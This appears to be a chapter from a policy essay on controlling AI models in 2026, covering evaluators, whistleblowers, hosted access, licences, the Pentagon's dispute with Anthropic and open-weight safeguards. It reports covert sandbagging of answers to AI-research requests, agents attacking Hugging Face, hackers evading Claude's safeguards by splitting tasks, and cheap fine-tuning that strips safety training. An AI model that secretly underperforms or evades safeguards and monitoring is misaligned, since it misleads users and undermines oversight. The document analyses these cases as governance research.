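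OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, but it stood by the dismissals. In November it signed the agreements with outside assessors that the researchers had feared it might abandon. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on October 29, twenty House Democrats asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. Two employees had warned managers about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but Congress learned about the danger from a newspaper. The Democrats complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned these employees.

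About 600 employees at Google DeepMind signed a letter urging the company not to give in to the Pentagon over a contract, but the company signed the contract anyway. In the view of Andreas Kirsch, who campaigns for union recognition there, DeepMind had relied on trust and good leadership instead of formal governance, and this failed when the government applied pressure (cited in thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). thezvi thinks the signatories could have changed the result only by striking or resigning, which they did not do.

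Kirsch and a British union for technology workers responded by seeking recognition, so that staff could bargain collectively. Recognition might give staff less say over military work than they hope. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the law can force it to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. A lawful strike must also concern matters such as working conditions or duties. So staff would do better to demand a right not to be assigned to weapons projects than to demand that Google cancel a contract.

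### What embedded evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators work beside a developer's staff without being its employees, and in October 2026 they were still negotiating what they could say afterwards. In September, Amodei had promised that they would publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators, according to the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

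To keep trade secrets from competitors, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A company has good reason to worry about an evaluator who sees both its unreleased models and a rival's. But staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and the ban on working at two developers at once would make it difficult for a small organisation to compare several of them.

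Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It said it reserved the right to approve new firms' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

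These answers do not resolve the hardest cases, where the material a developer wants to redact is also the evidence for the evaluator's conclusions. This happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Evaluators also have reasons to censor themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack is an example. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had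 influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The public letter from more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for broad access, independence and protection from retaliation. These demands depend on each other because an evaluator with complete control over her report can still write only about what the company let her see, and she may hesitate to use that control if the company can drop her afterwards. A law could fix the second problem by requiring developers to admit a qualified evaluator and having someone else choose which one. The White House accord of September 2026 listed independent evaluation among its measures but did not specify how to carry it out.

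### Testing without an invitation

Many researchers test AI models through ordinary accounts, without any special agreement. To check whether the safeguards work, they have to try to get round them, which a developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer can then close the account. It might also threaten to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against accessing computers without authorization, although it is unclear how far that law applies to someone who only sends forbidden questions to a hosted model.

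In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers. It also concerns flaws in computer security, so it may not protect a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm.

In 2024, a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that developers make two promises to anyone who tests their systems in good faith and reports the findings responsibly. The first was not to sue. The second was not to suspend the researcher's account, or at least to offer an independent appeal. The second promise probably matters more from day to day, because a developer can suspend an account in seconds, which ends the experiment immediately.

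Neither promise would cover every test. The developer can permit attacks on its own model, but only a hospital can permit a researcher to use that model against the hospital's network. Someone also has to decide who counts as acting in good faith, because a developer with that power can treat embarrassing research as abuse, and if nobody decides, an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A statute could require testers to register in advance, keep records and report dangerous results privately first, and could protect those who comply from lawsuits and suspension.

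### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

A researcher with an account in good standing may still not get the model she thinks she is using. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page document describing its safety tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that, according to a paragraph in this document, the system deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user when it detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Requests about cybersecurity or biology that triggered a safeguard went openly to a less capable model.

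Anthropic's terms already prohibited some of this work, and the company said that enforcing the ban through safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break the terms. It later said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so a visible one would have taken longer to make robust. An invisible safeguard, it said, could target fewer requests, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with very few mistaken interventions.

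The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, or three requests in every 10,000. The figure does not measure the effect on AI researchers. If they sent one request in every 1,000 and all the affected requests were theirs, the system would weaken 30 per cent of the answers they received.

Secretly giving researchers poor code was worse than refusing their requests, because it could produce false findings. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to code two training methods, and the system flags only one request. The model writes deliberately poor code for that method and good code for the other. The team compares the two without knowing this, and may publish the wrong conclusion. If the model had refused, the team would have known to write the code itself.

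The criticism came from people who often disagree about AI safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Howard, who had made a similar objection to licensing in 2023, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. The objection about competition is fair, but it would apply equally if Anthropic restricted the model openly.

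Anthropic ended the secrecy within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that software developers connecting to Fable 5 would receive a reason for each refusal. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the system. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

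The researchers had won the right to know about the limit without any law requiring Anthropic to grant it, but they still lacked access to the model without the limit. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and was one of the policy's fiercest critics, could at least now test whether the model restricted his work. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert writes that the hidden manipulation damaged his trust in the company more than an open restriction would have. He argues that science cannot advance inside a single company, because other people have to test its ideas independently. He wanted Anthropic to check the identities of academics and nonprofit researchers and then give them the model without these safeguards, an arrangement that would still let Anthropic choose who qualified.

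## Hosted access, licences and terms of use

Anthropic could weaken Fable 5 for one group of users, and change that policy within about a day, because customers used the model through a service the company controlled. A developer that hands over a copy of its model has to rely on a licence or contract instead. It can include the same limits, but may never learn that someone has broken them, and a powerful customer may refuse to accept them.

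### How hosted access works

Suppose the company in the running example sells access to its new model, even though the model is good at finding security holes. Shevlane divides the controls the company needs into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. The company needs both, because a user who can fine-tune the model freely can remove the use controls.

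The company first decides whom to admit. It can accept anyone with a credit card, or ask for proof of identity, an employer and a description of the project. Checks like these can replace changes to the model. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. The company can also admit people in tiers, so that a hospital's security team gets functions that a new customer does not.

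The interface determines what an admitted user can do. It normally returns only the model's answers, but the developer can give particular people more access. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher who wants to study how a model works could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. The researcher could then examine the inside of the model without getting a copy, but would have to trust the developer to run the tool properly.

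Because every request goes through the company's service, the company can log who sent it and what the model answered. Automatic filters flag possible misuse, but most of the requests they flag are harmless. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attempts to break into someone's network. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those attempts, and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. The company therefore can't treat a single flag as proof of misuse. It has to look for accounts that keep setting off the filter, and decide whether to warn the user, limit the account or close it.

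Closing accounts matters because filters sometimes fail. If a filter stops 95 per cent of an attacker's attempts and he can keep trying, he has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. If each blocked attempt also carries a one-in-five chance that the company closes his account, his chance of succeeding before he loses the account is about 21 per cent. Monitoring is much less useful when the company doesn't know who its customers are, because an attacker who can open ten accounts under false names raises his chance of succeeding to about 90 per cent.

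In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had got past its safeguards partly by making each task look harmless. Anthropic noticed them in September, closed their accounts over the following ten days and warned the organisations affected. By then the hackers had broken into a few of the organisations. If the hackers had been running a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine and no accounts to close.

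### Restricted releases in 2026

A developer can also limit a whole release to chosen users. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The ruling also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

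This is close to what the five researchers wanted for their own model, since it gives defenders a head start. But it helps only the defenders the company invites. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model more than a bank does, but is harder to vet.

In June, Anthropic published its safety tests for Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Separating models this way lets a developer sell one with safeguards to the public and keep a more permissive one for users it has checked.

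When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access to these capabilities through a programme called Daybreak. It can restrict access again if the testers misuse the model.

### What the law adds

The developers chose the users, functions and dates for these releases. The law regulates how they protect the weights more closely than it regulates those choices. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to keep the model and the computers that hold it adequately secure, and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter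 on safety and security.

Developers that sign must say which kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, and must guard against their own staff as well as outsiders. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Complete security may be out of reach. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of defence, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

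Better security reduces the five researchers' control. If very few staff can copy the weights, none of the five can publish the model in protest or give a copy to an outside evaluator. This guards against the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes the five rely more on formal channels, such as a protected right to report.

Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Both deadlines count from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they would not have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

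The code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, but does not require it or specify who should qualify. Companies are likely to judge applicants by their employer, country and track record, which are easy to check. Students, independent researchers and people in countries the company doesn't serve will then find it hard to get access, however good their reasons, and they have no right to appeal a refusal.

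Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers may have data from the largest social media platforms, and a platform can ask for changes to a request only on limited grounds. A similar rule for AI models would let a university security researcher apply to a public body instead of to the company whose model she wants to test. The regulator would need experts who could tell a serious research plan from a cover story, and it might take longer to decide than the company would.

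Shevlane anticipated the complaint that hosted access gives developers too much power. He argued that governments could set standards for who gets which functions, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also proposed a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access. Such an organisation would particularly help university laboratories, many of which cannot afford to run and monitor a hosted service and so, in practice, can only publish a model's weights or keep the model private.

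Neither proposal would let the people who built the model decide who can use it. The five researchers could still only ask the company to cut off a customer who misuses the model, or to restore access for a customer it had wrongly cut off. If they left the company, they might need its permission to use the model at all.

### Licences on published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence that permits use on certain conditions. Behavioural-use licences ban particular uses. In 2022, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers released the language model BLOOM under a licence that prohibited, among other things, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone would commit a crime. Anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version, had to impose the same restrictions.

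The people who built BLOOM also set its licence terms, which is rare for a large model. Licences that ban some uses have become common for smaller projects. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. Critics object that terms such as "harm" are vague, and that these licences are not open source in the usual sense, which allows any use.

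Meta's licence for its Llama models includes both safety and commercial terms. An attached policy bans uses such as warfare and espionage, and a clause in the licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get separate permission from Meta. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence and the user must then delete the model, but Meta has no way of checking that the user has done so.

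A company that lets users download its model may not find out when they breach the licence, because the model runs on their own computers. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. This became known because they had published a paper about it. Meta said that it had not authorised the use, but it could do little to stop it. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The company could relax its ban on military use at any time, and the researchers who had built the model had no right to object.

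Normally only the party that grants a licence can sue over a breach. Someone harmed by the breach might sue the user on other grounds, such as negligence, but usually cannot enforce a contract between two other parties. The developer may also struggle to show that it lost any money, since it gave the model away.

Another weakness of a contract is that it binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a company downloads a model, accepts the licence and passes a copy to a second company that never sees the terms. The developer has no contract with the second company. Copyright would still bind that company, since nobody may copy a protected work without permission, even without a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright.

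It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because American law requires a human author and an automatic process set the billions of numbers in the file. The five researchers wrote the training code and chose the data, which might count as creative decisions. Meta relied on copyright in March 2023, when it asked the software-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first Llama model. GitHub removed it, so no judge had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. Trade secret law gives little protection to an open-weight model, because the weights stop being secret when the developer publishes them.

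The available evidence on compliance is discouraging. James Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a project used a model, it dropped the restrictive terms and offered the result under a more permissive licence. Many of the people who dropped the terms may have been careless rather than dishonest. The study doesn't show how many used a model for something its licence banned, which is much harder to count.

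A licence probably has the most effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank already risks prison, so he has little reason to worry about breaching its licence.

### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

Shevlane suggested that developers could use hosted access to deny AI to governments that would use it for political repression. Anthropic tried to impose a more modest restriction on its own government and had to rely largely on a contract to do so.

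American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that the Pentagon obtained through Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the terms a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

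Claude Gov therefore left Anthropic with much less control than its ordinary service, as the table shows.

| What the developer can do | Claude, hosted commercially | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Llama, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor requests | Yes | No | No |
| Intervene when it detects misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Yes | Yes, before delivery | Yes, but users can remove it |
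| Alter or withdraw the copy in use | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he said that existing law had not been written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

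At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

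Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits.

### Two courts, two rulings

The California case concerned a law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had also penalised the company without first giving it a chance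 to respond. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic himself. Two days after signing it, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The outcome depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*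 (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company meant well, but held that its motives did not matter under this law.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to object |
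| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The Washington ruling matters more in practice because one valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption.

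The majority's reasoning is awkward for developers. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges worried because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". They feared that a defence system might fail to respond when the military needed it, and noted that Claude had already refused some government requests. The California ruling describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

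A developer may therefore be safer putting a limit only in the contract, where the customer can ignore it without being detected, than training the model to observe it. Yet nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

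There is a reasonable case for the majority's reading, because a weapon that won't fire is useless to a soldier whether its maker acted from malice or principle. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, so it has a chance to find such refusals in advance. It can also decline to buy the model, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

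Further rulings may follow in both cases. The government had appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order in the spring. In Washington, Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling stretches a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover potentially every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

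### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a technology company. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. Michael added that Anthropic had proposed requiring officers to telephone the company for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, it was a poor proposal, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

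Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customer what Claude can do safely. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. The people who train and test a model are well placed to judge whether it will mistake a civilian for a soldier, and the Pentagon could check their judgement with its own tests. Whether the government should be allowed to analyse Americans' data on a huge scale is mainly a political question. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that, although they can explain what the technology makes possible.

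But refusing to sell a model does not give a company control over the military. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, they would have come much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of. A developer that refuses alone keeps its own model out of the work and loses the contract, but the work can go ahead with another model.

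Congress could resolve much of this by passing a law limiting both uses. The Pentagon would then have to obey the limits whichever model it bought, and a developer would not lose business by insisting on them. The phrase "all lawful uses" would also become less worrying, because fewer of the disputed uses would be lawful.

Some researchers at rival companies supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief in a personal capacity. They could tell the judges what they thought of the designation, but only their employers could negotiate the terms on which the military used the companies' models.

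## What control remains after a model's weights are published

Suppose the company in the running example publishes the weights of the five researchers' model under a licence that bans hacking, and strangers download the file 30,000 times in the first month. The company can no longer see what they do with it or make them stop. Any remaining control has to come from something the company built into the file before release, or from laws that apply to the people who now have it.

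### Which powers end with a download

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone has downloaded a model, the developer loses all the powers of a host over that copy. The developer still controls the download page, which the table shows separately.

| Power | Hosted model | Download page | Copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sees every request | Can count downloads | Sees nothing |
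| Limit | Can refuse users and requests | Can make users register first | Can only rely on the licence |
| Patch | Repairs it for everyone at once | Can post a safer version | Has to hope the user installs the safer version |
| Revoke | Can close an account | Can refuse further downloads | Can end the licence, but not the use |
| Withdraw | Can switch it off | Can take it down | Has no means of doing so |

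*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which later reached more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

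*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that many products can use the same open model and so have the same flaw, which remains in each product until its maker adopts a repaired version. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

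A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still be able to answer them. The developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data. Someone who downloads the model then has to train it on the missing information, which should be harder than bypassing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Before training, a program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and passed the roughly 92 per cent that contained few or none. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another, a second program checked the flagged documents intended for the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took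 less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. The original test was a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version that did not show the model the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored near chance on this version and did no worse than an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

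O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were still substantially resistant to learning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps.

The computing took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Collecting suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The researchers used an existing collection whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Nobody yet knows how much text a real attack would need. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, though a state weapons laboratory would already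 have the experts.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a web search. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training. The models were also small and much less capable than frontier models, and multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could help someone carry out laboratory work.

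Filtering seems to work for specialised facts because they appear in relatively few documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language or agreeing to harmful requests. It would also be a problem for the five researchers, whose model finds security holes because it understands software. A model that knew too little about software to find the holes would be much less useful for repairing them. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

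### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a model to resist later changes. One approach simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until those attacks make little progress. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use dangerous information that someone had supplied, which filtering could not do. But further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid this protection, so a law firm adapting a model to legal work could weaken such a safeguard by accident.

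Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering sufficiently difficult. The safeguards in common use are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. A defence that raised the cost to $50,000 would deter most individuals. But if one group paid that and posted the altered model online, 10,000 people could download it, at an average cost of $5 each. A safeguard therefore has to be too expensive to remove even for the best-funded person willing to share the altered model.

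OpenAI tested a well-funded attack on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that the attacker had technical skill, relevant data and computing worth at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

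The altered model had lost its safety training and refused almost no harmful requests. Its scores also improved considerably on many of the biology tests. In OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly better than the company's o3 model on one measure and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. Outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five percentage points above DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model with access to web browsing.

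The attack achieved little in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software, but its improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program could make them unnoticed.

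| Safeguard | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | Researchers removed it for less than $200 |
| Training to refuse | gpt-oss-120b | Refusals fell almost to zero under a well-funded attack |
| Tamper resistance added after the main training | Various models | Usually failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion weights | Substantially resisted 10,000 steps, but failed against a combined attack |

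OpenAI concluded that it could release the model because neither the comparison with o3 nor the comparison with other open models gave it enough reason not to. The second comparison is weaker because the team did not give the other open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If five releases in a row each raised a dangerous capability by 4 per cent, none would stand out, but together they would raise it by about 22 per cent.

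OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The model still did as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving the documents on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of them in *Deep Ignorance*, so OpenAI's result does not necessarily contradict theirs. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer carries it out. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

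Tests of tamper resistance are hard to compare too, because researchers use different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models. A regulator would need something similar to set a minimum standard. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests as attacks improved, although a poor result would come too late for any model already public.

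### Marked copies and locked copies

A developer that cannot prevent misuse may still want to know which model someone used. It can train its model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, then put those questions to an online service it suspects of using the model. If an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each expected answer by accident, the chance that it gives all five answers to five independent questions is one in a quadrillion. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues reported that such marks survived further training in the 11 models they tested.

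A mark identifies the model but not the person using it, because everyone downloads the same file. To trace a leak, the developer would have to give each recipient a slightly different copy and record who received which. This could work for 50 universities that sign an agreement, but not for a public download page that doesn't check names. A mark is also useless if the developer never gets to query the model, as when a criminal runs it privately.

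The developer could instead try to label the model's outputs so that people can recognise AI-generated text or images. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model can label everything the model produces. Someone running a downloaded model can omit the label or alter the model so that it no longer produces one.

Locking the weights gives the developer more control. The developer sends each customer an encrypted file that works only inside a protected area of an approved chip. Once the chip proves to the developer's server that it is genuine and running approved software, the server sends it the key. If the key expires every week, the developer can stop a copy by refusing to renew the key. A hospital could run such a model in its own building without sending patients' records to the developer.

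This security depends on the chips. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. One leak is enough to make the weights public, so even small risks add up across many customers. If 1,000 customers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

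Locked weights also lack most of what researchers want from open ones. A university team could not examine the weights or change them freely, and the developer could still stop the team from using the model. The arrangement is similar to hosted access, except that the model runs on the customer's own machine.

### What European law can still do

The EU's AI Act regulates open-weight models mainly before release. A developer is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties if it publishes a model's weights, and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts companies with large numbers of users, as Meta's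 licence for Llama does.

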